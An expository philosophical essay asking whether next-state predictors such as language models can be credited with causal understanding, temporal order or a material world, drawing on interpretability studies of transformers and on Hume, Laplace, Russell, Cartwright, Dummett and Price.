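# Whether a system that only predicts successive states can be credited with causal understanding, temporal order or a material world

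## What a next-state predictor is and what might be credited to it

A next-state predictor receives a sequence one item at a time and, at each step, gives a probability for every item that could come next. The items may be words, musical notes, frames of a video or positions of a planet. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Could such a system understand why things happen, in what order they happen, and that lasting things exist apart from its input? And if somebody says that it does, is that a fact about the system, or is the speaker only applying their own concepts to it?

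The predictor computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of the item at step t+1 given all the items up to step t. Multiplying the predictions for successive steps gives a probability for any longer continuation, so a system that predicts one step ahead perfectly, whatever the history, can in principle give the correct probability of any future sequence.

Suppose a signal lamp repeats the sequence red, amber, green, amber. After red or green, a good predictor gives amber a probability of 1. After amber, the next colour is green if the lamp was previously red, and red if it was previously green. A predictor that starts on amber has no earlier colour to use, so it can do no better than give red and green a probability of 1/2 each.

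The colour is the observation, which is all that the predictor receives. The position of the lamp's mechanism is the hidden state, meaning the condition of the source that produced the observation. The lamp has three colours but four positions, because two positions both show amber. Someone who knew the mechanism would start by giving each position a probability of 1/4. Seeing amber first would rule out two positions and leave the other two at 1/2 each, and after the next colour the position would be known from then on. With a noisy source, some uncertainty may always remain.

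Researchers call a summary of the history a "belief state" if it is as good as the full history for predicting the future. The exact condition, given in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), is that any bounded quantity that depends on future items has the same expected value given the summary as given the full history. "Belief" is a technical term here, and even a card with the lamp's current position written on it would satisfy the definition.

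### Three meanings of "only predicts"

People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" may mean that its training rewarded only prediction, or that its output consists only of predictions. Or they may mean that it contains only a rule pairing inputs with outputs, like a table with one row for each possible history. The third claim makes "only" dismissive, but people usually support it with facts about training or output.

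As a claim about training, the phrase is false of commercial chatbots, because developers go on to tune them on instructions and human ratings. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that such tuning gives chatbots a new function, since a thing's function can change when its makers start to optimise it for something new. They compare chatbots to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because the manufacturer reworked it for play. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer, however many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated it for that. This seems a fair point about chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a pure predictor that nobody has retrained,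 which is the harder case.

The phrase is true as a claim about output. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction (predicting the next word or piece of a word) "an engineering fact" about what such a model does. That fact doesn't settle how the model makes its predictions. One system might predict the lamp from a stored table of histories and another by tracking the mechanism's position, and their outputs would be identical. Such a table also grows quickly. If three symbols can occur in any order, there are 59,049 histories of length ten and about 7 × 10²³ of length fifty. A system of realistic size has to compress, and finding out what the compressed version looks like requires examining the system. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats it as a fallacy to argue that a language model could not be a good model of some cognitive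 capacity because its operations are merely next-token predictions.

We can't validly infer what a predictor contains from what it was trained to do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point with an analogy to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. *Predictive Minds* (2023) describes the more general view that a trained model is a different object from the process that trained it and need not share that process's objective. Neither argument shows what a predictor does contain.

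Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of one such predictor in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They built a source with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C, and trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. The network never received the hidden states. From the source's design, the researchers could calculate the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the three states after any string of letters. Plotted as points in a triangle, these probabilities form a fractal. The researchers then fitted a probe, a simple function trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, to the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. On a plane within that 64-dimensional space, the activity formed very nearly the same fractal.

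Shai and colleagues checked in several ways whether the probe itself had created the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which ideal probabilities went with which string, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The lamp shows why training to predict one step ahead would produce more than that step requires. After either red or green, the best prediction is amber, with certainty. A system that kept only this prediction would go wrong one step later, when it had to predict either green or red. Shai and colleagues tested this on a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit fixed by the first two. Many distinct belief states of this source share the same next-bit prediction. Distances between the network's internal states still tracked distances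 between ideal beliefs closely (R², the share of variation accounted for, was 0.95), but tracked those between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31).

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024), however, proves that for some sources there is a next-token predictor in which the layer feeding the output is not a belief state. This could happen with the lamp. A transformer can consult the whole history again at every step, so after red its last layer need hold only "amber next", and it can look back at the red once the amber has arrived. The two-random-bits experiment fits this result, since the researchers found the belief states only when they combined all the layers.

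So training a system to predict the next item neither rules out an internal representation of the source, often called a world model, nor guarantees one in any particular place. The positive evidence comes from tiny systems with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the pattern to update its predictions, which limits what can be concluded about the network.

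### What is up for attribution

Even if a predictor never makes a mistake about the lamp, one can still ask whether it grasps why the lamp turned green. A good explanation of why it did would mention the mechanism and imply what would happen if somebody jammed it. Jamming the mechanism is an intervention, which means setting something from outside. Dummett's case of the intelligent trees raises the question of whether a system that only watches could ever arrive at the idea of an intervention.

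Whether the predictor grasps the order of events is a separate question, because its inputs may arrive in a different order from the one in which the events happened. If signals from two lamps travel over cables of very different lengths, the signal from the later flash may arrive first. A system could predict these arrivals perfectly without any notion that the flashes happened in an objective order.

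Whether the predictor can be credited with a material world depends on whether anything in it amounts to the thought that a lamp is there between one look and the next, or would be there if nobody looked. One of these attributions can be correct without the others. A ship's log with times in it gives the order of events but not their causes. A system might keep track of a mechanism that persists between observations but have no basis for predicting what would happen if someone interfered with it.

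Capacity, representation, belief and understanding are also different things. A system has a capacity if it can do something reliably, such as name the next colour. It represents the lamp's position if something inside it stands for that position. Belief is usually thought to require more, because the system must take something to be true and can be mistaken about it. Understanding requires more still, or is perhaps something different, a grasp of how things are related. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into two main families. Model-based accounts identify it with a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties, while ability-based accounts identify it with what the system can do.

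Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. A scientist who equates understanding with test scores will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who cares about internal structure will prefer EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION also does better on an ability-based account that counts performance on new cases, because it succeeds when given a time that is not in the table and LOOK-UP fails.

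Some philosophers would add requirements to either family, such as the right causal history for the system's states or some conscious experience. Many accounts treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and knowledge as a kind of belief, but there is dispute about whether current AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such accounts could instead use representations that fall short of belief.

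They also insist on separating what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence for it. The fractal in the transformer is evidence of the right kind on a model-based account, but on an ability-based account it is at most a clue to how the system would perform elsewhere. Even a model-based theorist may want the system to use its inner structure, since it would be odd to credit someone with understanding a law that was encoded in their brain but that they constantly misapplied. It therefore matters whether the transformer uses its fractal, which has not been tested.

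### Hume's two definitions of cause

Of the classical theories of causation, David Hume's offers the best case for crediting a predictor with causal understanding. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume looked for the experience that gives people the idea that a cause makes its effect happen. In a single collision of billiard balls, he found only one motion followed by another. Further collisions add nothing new to the balls, but they lead the observer to expect the second motion on seeing the first. Hume concluded that the idea of necessity comes from this acquired habit of moving in thought from the first motion to the second.

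Hume defined "cause" twice. Both definitions require a cause to come before another object and be next to it. The first also requires regular succession, meaning that all objects like the first stand in the same relations to objects like the second. The second instead requires the two objects to be so united that the idea of one leads the mind to form the idea of the other, and the perception of one leads it to form a livelier idea of the other.

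Both define causes, and neither specifies what it takes to believe in one. But a predictor seems to lack nothing that they require. Its training extracts regular successions. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) treats a language model as an aggregate of a very large number of probabilistic laws relating inputs to outputs, which matches the first definition except that probabilities replace strict constancy. The lamp predictor seems to fit the second definition too. When red comes in, its probability for amber goes to 1 because of past repetition. In the later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume wrote that on the appearance of the cause "the mind anticipates the senses", which would also describe next-state prediction if "system" replaced "mind".

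In *Of the reason of animals*, Hume credited dogs with causal inference. A dog infers its master's anger from his tone of voice and expects to be punished. If the beatings begin to follow a different sign, the dog's conclusions change accordingly. Hume thought that animals perceive no real connection among objects and cannot argue their way to a general principle. He thought they infer from custom alone, as people do. If custom is enough for a dog, the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who denies causal belief to a machine that has learned the same regularities.

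This argument can be resisted in at least two places. One is the word "feel". Hume often describes the passage from cause to effect as something felt, and nobody has shown that a predictor feels anything. But Millican, in *Notes on Hume on Causation*, observes that Hume sometimes speaks of a feeling and often writes as if the crucial impression were simply the inference itself. On the second reading, the predictor could qualify even if it feels nothing.

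The lamp raises a more serious difficulty. Red always comes just before amber, so by Hume's first definition red causes amber, and a predictor that passes from one to the other would count as believing it. Most people would say that the mechanism produces both colours and that neither causes the other. In the *Enquiry* Hume restated his first definition as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but the two are not equivalent, because the amber light still comes on if someone covers the red glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) reads Kant as holding that a rule saying one appearance constantly follows another does not yet contain the concept of cause, because it contains no necessity.

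The two definitions also differ on where causation lies. Millican says the first looks objective, since it depends on sequences of events, and the second looks relative to an observer. When Hume says which things are causes, he relies overwhelmingly on the first. But he also warned that the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects", so that people mistake their own habit of expectation for a force in the things they watch. The warning applies equally to someone watching a predictor, who sees red go in and amber come out and credits the system with a belief that connects them.

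It is still unclear whose standard should decide whether the predictor has the belief. Hume argued that because animals' outward actions resemble ours, their inner workings probably do too. LOOK-UP and EQUATION make that argument risky for machines, because machines that work very differently inside can produce similar outputs. Looking inside helps, but the observer still has to interpret what is there. Shai and colleagues compared their network with hidden states they had written into the source themselves, and they note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequence. For example, a drum with eight positions that runs through the colours twice per turn gives the same lights as a drum with four. The researchers have a principled reason to prefer the smallest mechanism, since the statistics of the sequence identify it, but those statistics don't show that the mechanism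 is a lamp. Two people could agree on every number inside the predictor and every prediction it will ever make, and still disagree about whether it believes that red brings on amber. One of them may be wrong about the machine, or they may only mean different things by "believes", and it is not obvious what would settle which.

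## Laplace's calculator and the domino computer

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a predictor that knows every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment, and can analyse all these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. This assumes determinism, the doctrine that the laws of physics and the complete state of the universe at one time together fix its state at every later time. Unlike the lamp predictor, which had to infer a hidden state from the colours it received, Laplace's predictor is given the whole state and assigns a probability of 1 to a single future.

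If any predictor understands why things happen, Laplace's calculator should. Laplace seems to have thought of it as dealing with causes. Ismael (2019) notes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that, before describing it, he called the present state of the universe the effect of its past and the cause of its future.

A small calculation shows why the word "cause" is awkward here. Suppose someone throws a stone straight up and notes its height in metres once a second. Gravity takes about 10 metres per second off its upward speed every second, so successive heights obey the equation

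hₜ₊₁ − 2hₜ + hₜ₋₁ = −10.

If the first two heights are 0 and 15, the next is 2 × 15 − 0 − 10 = 20, and after that come 15 and 0. One height would not be enough, because a stone at 15 metres may be going up or down, just as amber alone doesn't show which colour comes next. Two successive heights determine all the later ones and all the earlier ones. Someone who saw only 15 and then 20 could rearrange the equation to calculate that the stone had been at 0 a second before it was at 15.

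### Russell's case against causes

Bertrand Russell thought that physics no longer needed the notion of cause. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) observed that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy, and he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He objected to the principle "same cause, same effect", which is useful only if causes recur. Putting a penny in a slot machine may cause a ticket to come out, but an earthquake might upset the machine before it does, so the penny alone does not guarantee the ticket. To guarantee it, the cause must include more and more of the surroundings, and the more it includes, the less likely the whole cause is to recur.

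Physicists avoid this difficulty because their equations apply to states that have never occurred before. Ismael's *Causation in a Physical World* quotes Russell's description of such equations for gravitation. Given the bodies' positions and velocities at one instant, or their positions at two, we can in theory calculate their positions at any other instant, "earlier or later", as with the stone.

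Russell argued that people usually think a cause fixes its effect, but not the reverse, because they describe the cause precisely and the effect vaguely. A death, for instance, may have had many causes. But if the cause is "a dose of arsenic" and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects.

If Russell is right, a predictor can't be faulted for having equations but no notion of cause, because physicists at their best would be in the same position.

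### Cartwright's reply

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) agreed that nobody can derive causal laws from "laws of association", which state how often things go together, but argued that people cannot do without causal laws. Her example was a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but TIAA admitted in the letter that buying a policy would not make her live longer. A good predictor should raise its estimate of someone's lifespan on learning that they have a policy, but anyone who bought one in order to live longer would be wasting their money.

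*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann, 2024) gives a textbook case of 700 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| Patients | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The drug looks harmful in each group and helpful overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Whether a doctor should prescribe it depends on information that is not in the table. If high blood pressure makes patients irritable, so that they skip the drug, then the right comparison is within each group, and the drug does harm. If instead the drug lowers blood pressure, the combined row is the right one, because separating the groups hides the drug's main benefit. A predictor could reproduce every number in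 the table without having any basis for choosing between these explanations.

Cartwright proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every situation that holds all the other causal factors fixed. This condition mentions causal factors, so it cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Holding everything fixed does not help either. The graduate school at Berkeley rejected a larger share of women than of men, but the difference mostly disappeared when statisticians compared applicants within departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of discrimination, but nobody would have accepted it if the difference had disappeared only when the statisticians grouped applicants by their skill at roller skating. People know which factor matters because they already know something about what causes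 rejection.

This is a strong objection to a predictor that has only statistics, but Laplace's intellect has much more. It could take the present state of the world, change it so that a particular patient swallows the drug, and calculate what follows. Ismael explains why that might work. Laws about the universe as a whole describe which complete histories are possible, and don't cover a variable that somebody has set independently of its usual causes. Laws about the parts and their interactions do cover it, because we can apply them to rearranged parts. So the intellect has what it needs to answer the doctor's question, provided it calculates forwards from the change and doesn't alter the past.

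### Where the direction comes from

The equations give no reason to assume that a blow to a moving object leaves its earlier positions unchanged. Heitmann illustrates this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example of a thrown ball that meets a tennis racket. Suppose a racket strikes the stone downwards at its highest point, 20 metres, hard enough to change the −10 in the equation to −18 for that one step. If we keep the height before the blow at 15, the height after it comes out as 7, but if we keep the height after the blow at 15, the height before it comes out as 7. Both calculations are correct, so the belief that the blow changes only what comes after it must come from somewhere other than the equations.

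The philosophers of physics David Albert and Barry Loewer look for the source of time's direction in statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave. Albert starts from three assumptions. The first is the ordinary laws of motion, which work equally well in both directions of time. The second, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements of particles would give the same large-scale condition, so a gas spread through a room has more entropy than the same gas squeezed into a corner. The third is a probability distribution over the detailed arrangements that fit a given large-scale condition. Together, these assumptions make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy rises from the beginning of the universe onwards. Albert and Loewer call this system the Mentaculus, after a "probability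 map of the universe" in the film *A Serious Man*.

To get from entropy to causes, Ismael suggests holding fixed everything people could find out about the present large-scale state of the world, including what is in libraries and databases, and then making a small local change. This alters the probabilities of later large-scale events but not the large-scale past. Striking a match makes a fire in the next minute more likely but doesn't affect whether it rained yesterday. The details are disputed. Mathias Frisch has pointed out that other assumptions would work as well, such as randomness in the initial arrangement of particles, and David Wallace thinks the uniformity of the early universe matters, not its entropy. But all of them assume some difference between past and future, because the laws of motion don't contain one.

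On this account, causes with a direction exist only at a large scale. Blood pressure can be such a cause, but the motion of a single particle can't. Laplace's intellect would have to sort arrangements of particles into large-scale conditions before it could find any causes. Heitmann says the sorting should be fine enough that human senses and instruments can't detect the divisions, which brings the human point of view into the account. Ismael concludes that causes are partly inside the head and partly outside it. If so, the intellect has every physical fact on which causal claims depend, but it might still never think in terms of causes, since it never has to choose what to do.

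### A predictor inside its own world

Laplace's intellect seems to look at the universe from outside. Ismael asks what would happen if it were part of the universe and had to announce its forecasts. A box with a green light and a red light could be wired to take in a forecast of what it will do and then do the opposite. If the forecast is "green", it flashes red. A few lines of deterministic code would have the same effect, so the box is compatible with determinism. Yet every forecast the intellect gives the box will be false, however much the intellect knows and however fast it calculates. If f(c) is the colour the box flashes after the forecast c, a correct forecast needs c = f(c), and neither colour satisfies that.

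The predictor can't avoid this problem by giving probabilities. Someone could wire the box to flash red whenever the announced probability of green is at least 1/2, and green otherwise. The predictor would then never give the actual outcome a probability above 1/2.

Ismael argues that this is consistent with determinism, which guarantees a correct forecast only to someone who knows the total state of the universe, and nothing inside the universe can know that. However many bodies a predictor has recorded, there may be one more whose pull would change the result. Relativity makes the problem worse, since nothing travels faster than light. A predictor forecasting what will happen in its own room in an hour cannot yet know about a flash occurring now half a light-hour away, although the light will reach the room in thirty minutes. The forecast also interferes with the result. It is one of the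 causes of what the box does, so the predictor cannot work out the result without first working out its own forecast.

The limit doesn't apply to a forecast that isn't given to the box, or to one that somebody makes from outside. Ismael notes that interference hardly matters when people forecast tides, but is common in elections and stock markets, where people react to published predictions. If the box copied forecasts instead of doing the opposite, the predictor would be right whatever it announced, and so could choose the colour. Ismael thinks human decisions resemble this, which connects prediction to agency, the subject of Dummett's case of the trees.

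We can learn little about understanding from the box, however. The intellect may know the box's wiring perfectly and can explain why its own forecasts will fail. So a system can understand something very well and still fail to predict it. It is less obvious whether a system could predict something perfectly without understanding it.

### Why the domino stands

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model does not amount to human-level understanding. For them, a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They do not deny that AI systems could understand things in some other way.

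The first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Hofstadter imagines a large network of dominoes on springs, each of which pops up again shortly after it falls. Chains of falling dominoes can then carry signals that split, join and run in loops, so the network can work as a computer. This one tests whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The network then tests one possible divisor after another. If one divides the number, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch", and if none does, a signal runs down a "prime stretch".

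With 641 as the input, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. A system that tracked every domino would predict this correctly. If someone asked why a particular domino there stayed up, the system could answer that its neighbour never hit it, that nothing hit the neighbour either, and so on back to the start. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this answer is accurate, but they think it misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

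They have a point, because the explanation that 641 is prime covers cases that the explanation about neighbouring dominoes does not. The same domino would stay up for 643, which is also prime, and fall for 642, which is not. A marble run built to do the same test would give the same results. A tracker could predict each of these cases correctly, one at a time, without representing what 641 and 643 have in common.

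### A proof and an atom

The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi use Don Zagier's famously short proof that every prime with remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For such a prime p, the proof uses all triples of positive whole numbers x, y, z with x² + 4yz = p. An ingenious rule pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs off triples, and since the total is odd, at least one triple has no partner. That triple has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)².

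For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping the last two numbers exchanges the first two triples and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, so 13 = 3² + 2². This is easy to check, but it is much harder to see why Zagier chose those triples or which step is the clever one. Gupta and Pruthi say that a model which only follows the steps cannot explain either.

This seems a better argument against a proof checker than against a predictor. A checker only has to determine whether a given step is allowed. At most points in a proof many steps are allowed, and a predictor must pick the one a mathematician would take. To do that, it may need some representation of where the proof is going. With the dominoes, by contrast, only one next state is physically possible.

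The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. In it, electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to a lower one. The energy lost in the jump fixes the light's frequency. Bohr proposed this because heated gases give off light at a few sharp frequencies, called spectral lines, which existing physics could not explain. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper, who held that someone who pictures the orbits without knowing about this problem does not understand the theory as a solution to it. That is true, but it concerns why Bohr proposed the theory. A system that knew nothing about this problem could still correctly represent how the jumps produce the lines, and it would be strange to say that it understood nothing about atoms.

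### Could a predictor represent primality?

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a less demanding standard. A system understands a property of something, on this account, if it contains an adequate model of that thing, if the model tracks the property without memorising cases, and if the system can use the model to derive roughly correct claims about the property. There must also be "bridge principles", stable links between the parts of the model and the things they stand for. To separate learning from memorising, Freeborn uses the length of descriptions:

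L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Here L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of what one must add to the hypothesis to recover the data. A hypothesis that passes has compressed the data. Freeborn adds that compression is not enough, since a system can also compress data by using an accidental pattern.

By this standard, a system that simulates the domino computer understands how the dominoes fall and comes close to understanding primality. Simulating a machine that tests for primes is itself a way to test for primes, and it works on numbers that are new to the system. The system may lack only a bridge from a still divisor stretch to primality. Freeborn insists that a bridge counts only if it is fixed in advance and runs as part of the system, so it does not count if a person watching the simulation supplies it by reading the still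 dominoes as "prime".

Engineers could easily add a routine that prints "prime" at the right moment. But a bell at the end of the real prime stretch would do the same for the dominoes, and few people would say the dominoes then understood prime numbers. Freeborn calls the account "thin" and does not offer it as an analysis of the everyday word. The account seems to describe what it takes to track an abstract property reliably. Gupta and Pruthi want a system that also uses the property to explain what the dominoes do.

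Two of Freeborn's experiments show networks learning abstract properties that nobody labelled. In one, a small network learned a formula whose value is zero on the surface of a ring. It trained on 262,144 separate points, none of which carried any information about holes, and the surface it learned had one hole. The link between the network and this property is doubtful, though, because a separate program extracted the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another.

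The other experiment avoids this problem because the network gives the answers itself. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of those right but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. When Freeborn broke the network's scores down into waves of different frequencies, a few frequencies dominated, as one would expect if the scores depended mainly on the remainder of the sum. There is no reason to expect a table of memorised pairs to show that pattern or to succeed on new pairs.

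Freeborn doesn't think networks usually get this far. The "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that they tend to acquire a patchwork of rules that work locally. A predictor for the domino computer could easily end up like that. Suppose it learned to predict that the divisor stretch would stay still for 2, 3, 5 and every number not divisible by any of them. It would be right for about 90% of the numbers from 2 to 1,000, but wrong for numbers such as 49, 77 and 91.

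Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could simply include "641 is prime" among its states. They object that if states can contain anything, no failure could count against world models, and that the reply puts the understanding into the states by hand. This objection would be fair against a theorist who added the state afterwards to rescue the theory, but it has less force if researchers say beforehand what they expect to find and then run tests that a predictor could fail. They could check whether a trained predictor has the same internal signal for 641 and 643 and a different one for 642, and whether the signal stays the same when the spacing of the dominoes or the order of the divisors changes. They could also alter the signal and see whether the predictions for the divisor stretch and the prime stretch both change to match.

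So a predictor could represent the abstract fact, though it doesn't have to in order to predict correctly. Laplace's intellect has the least reason to do so, because it can follow every domino with no limit on computation. A system with limited computing power would save a lot of work by counting the input and testing whether that number is prime. That saving may not be enough to lead it to represent the fact, since primality is much less regular than a remainder. In Freeborn's addition experiment, training also penalised large values in the network, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier work had found that such networks go on memorising without that penalty.

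Even a predictor that passed all these tests might not understand the "because" in "the domino stands because 641 is prime". Nobody can make 641 composite, but adding one domino to the input stretch will make the divisor stretch fall. Freeborn sets causal understanding aside, but suggests that it would require a model to predict the results of interventions like this one, as well as which events tend to occur together. A predictor that had only watched other people set up the dominoes might correctly predict the result of adding one, without ever having added one itself.

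## Dummett's intelligent trees, observers that cannot act

A next-state predictor can't add a domino to the row, because somebody or something else decides what its sequence will contain. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagined intelligent trees with the same limitation. The trees can watch what goes on around them and discuss it with one another, but they can't intervene. Dummett asked whether they could have a concept of cause, and whether they would notice that causes come before their effects.

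Dummett thought that people get their concept of cause from acting, and that they could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting with cases in which the cause is something they do on purpose. In his view, if striking a match causes a flame, it must make sense to strike one in order to get a flame. The trees have no such cases, but he was inclined to think that they could still have some concept of cause, though not ours, and that its direction in time would be apparent to them.

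### The apple that jumps back onto the tree

To show why, Dummett described a world just like this one except that everything happens in reverse. He left people out of it, because intentions and memory are hard to make sense of backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip from ingredients in the soil. Then the apple starts to roll, picks up speed, bounces a few times, shoots into the air and attaches itself to a branch of an apple tree.

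Trees in this world would do badly if they tried to explain events by what came before. Nothing they could see in the resting apple would explain why it set off at that moment or in that direction. If they could see every molecule in the soil, they could in principle predict the apple's path, but the path would involve an enormous coincidence. Molecules all along it would happen to push the apple the same way just as it arrived, and the pushes would always land it on an apple tree. The trees would do better to explain each event by what happens afterwards.

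In the actual world, it works better to explain later events by earlier ones. Dummett concluded that the direction of causation reflects something in nature and is not just a way of talking. He added that people have themselves been mere observers of the heavens. Before Newton, they usually assumed that different laws held there, and it could have turned out that later events in the sky explained earlier ones.

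One might expect a next-state predictor to notice the direction too, because the reversed world would be harder to predict. But a perfect predictor would do equally well in both worlds, because the product of its predictions is the same whether we start from the first item or the last:

p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) … p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = p(xₙ) p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) … p(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ).

Suppose we film an apple that always falls from the same branch and comes to rest in one of eight places, all equally likely. The only uncertainty is where the apple will land if we run the film forwards, or where it will be in the opening frame if we run it backwards. A perfect predictor therefore gives the film a probability of 1/8 in either direction.

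The trees can predict equally well in either direction of time, so Dummett's asymmetry must lie in how well they can explain what they see. A predictor trained on the reversed film could get every frame right without explaining the coincidences. One direction might be harder for a predictor of limited size to learn, and this could leave some trace of the direction inside it. But the trees notice the direction because they want explanations, an interest Dummett gave them when he made them intelligent.

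### Causes and decisions

Huw Price, in *The practical arrow*, compares Dummett's view with one that Frank Ramsey put forward in 1929. Ramsey thought that the difference between cause and effect arises when people deliberate. Someone deciding what to do starts from a possible action and works out its consequences, and then their consequences. She treats her choice as irrelevant to the past, although an observer might treat it as evidence about the past. Ramsey wrote that the difference between cause and effect is "utterly foreign" to disinterested knowledge, which is the only kind the trees have. If he was right, the trees could know which events go together and in what order, but would have no reason to call the earlier ones causes.

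Price imagines that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a particular kind of doughnut. Someone who sees a woman choose one can reasonably think it more likely that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. To find out which causes which, Price imagines an agent producing each in turn. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving still tends to follow. If an experimenter induces the craving directly, it is no longer a reason to expect a childhood in Berlin. So the childhood causes the craving.

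Peter Menzies and Price had built the agency theory of causation on this idea in 1993, and *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014) defends and revises it. The theory compares causation to colour. On a familiar account, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so the concept depends on a human response. Sunsets could still have been red before anyone saw them, because people apply their present standards to times when nobody was there. Menzies and Price said that, in the same way, there could be causes in a world without agents.

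Earthquakes are a difficulty for this theory, because nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price replied that people extend the concept of causation by analogy, from things they can manipulate to things that resemble them. James Woodward objected that a small model of a plate may resemble the real thing and still leave out processes that matter at full size. The model and the plate have to be similar in their causes, so the theory can't use the resemblance to explain what causes are. Price answers that Woodward also needs some way to extend causal claims to places nobody can reach, such as the inside of the Sun. Price seems right about this, but his answer doesn't help the trees, because they can't manipulate anything and so have no first case to extend.

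Price compares observers that cannot act to people without tribes or nations, who would have no use for the word "foreigner". People on two sides of a border share the word but apply it to each other. In the same way, Price thinks, agents whose sense of time ran opposite to ours would share our concept of cause but see causes running the other way. He also thinks that creatures that never act could not use the concept at all, which is a stronger claim than Dummett's.

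Dummett agreed that agents have a special difficulty with backward causation. If a later event could cause an earlier one, someone might bring about the later event in order to make the earlier one have happened, which seems absurd. But he thought it was a bad argument to say that we can't affect the past because what has happened has happened. Suppose a father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago and prays that his son was among the survivors. Someone tells him that the son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. By the same reasoning, nobody should take shelter in an air raid, because a bomb either will kill them or won't.

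### Angels that only watch

Price's commentary is a reply to Ismael's *The Open Universe*, which argues that the future, unlike the past, seems open to us because we live in a world where entropy rises and we interfere with what we predict. Price asks whether an observer becomes an agent just by being one of the things it observes.

To show that it doesn't, Price borrows the angels who watch over Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In Price's version, they record and predict what people do, and want nothing. He then has each angel sit on one Berliner's shoulder and try to predict that person's behaviour. This unsettles some Berliners in ways the angel can't foresee, so making a prediction sometimes causes it to be wrong. Finally, Price imagines a mind related to its own body as such an angel is to its Berliner. He calls this mind an IGNUS, an information gathering but not utilising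 system, after the physicist Jim Hartle's term IGUS, an "information gathering and utilising system".

Price writes of an IGNUS that "Control simply isn't one of its words." It could predict that there will be footprints if its body walks across a beach, but it could not keep off the sand to avoid leaving them. It only tries to fit its beliefs to the world, whereas an agent also tries to fit the world to what it wants.

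This applies to any predictor whose output affects its later input, such as a language model that takes in each word it produces before predicting the next. This feedback makes the predictor part of what it predicts, but by Price's argument it doesn't make it an agent. Even if a box flashed whichever colour the predictor forecast, a predictor with no preference between the colours would have no reason to forecast one in order to make the box flash it.

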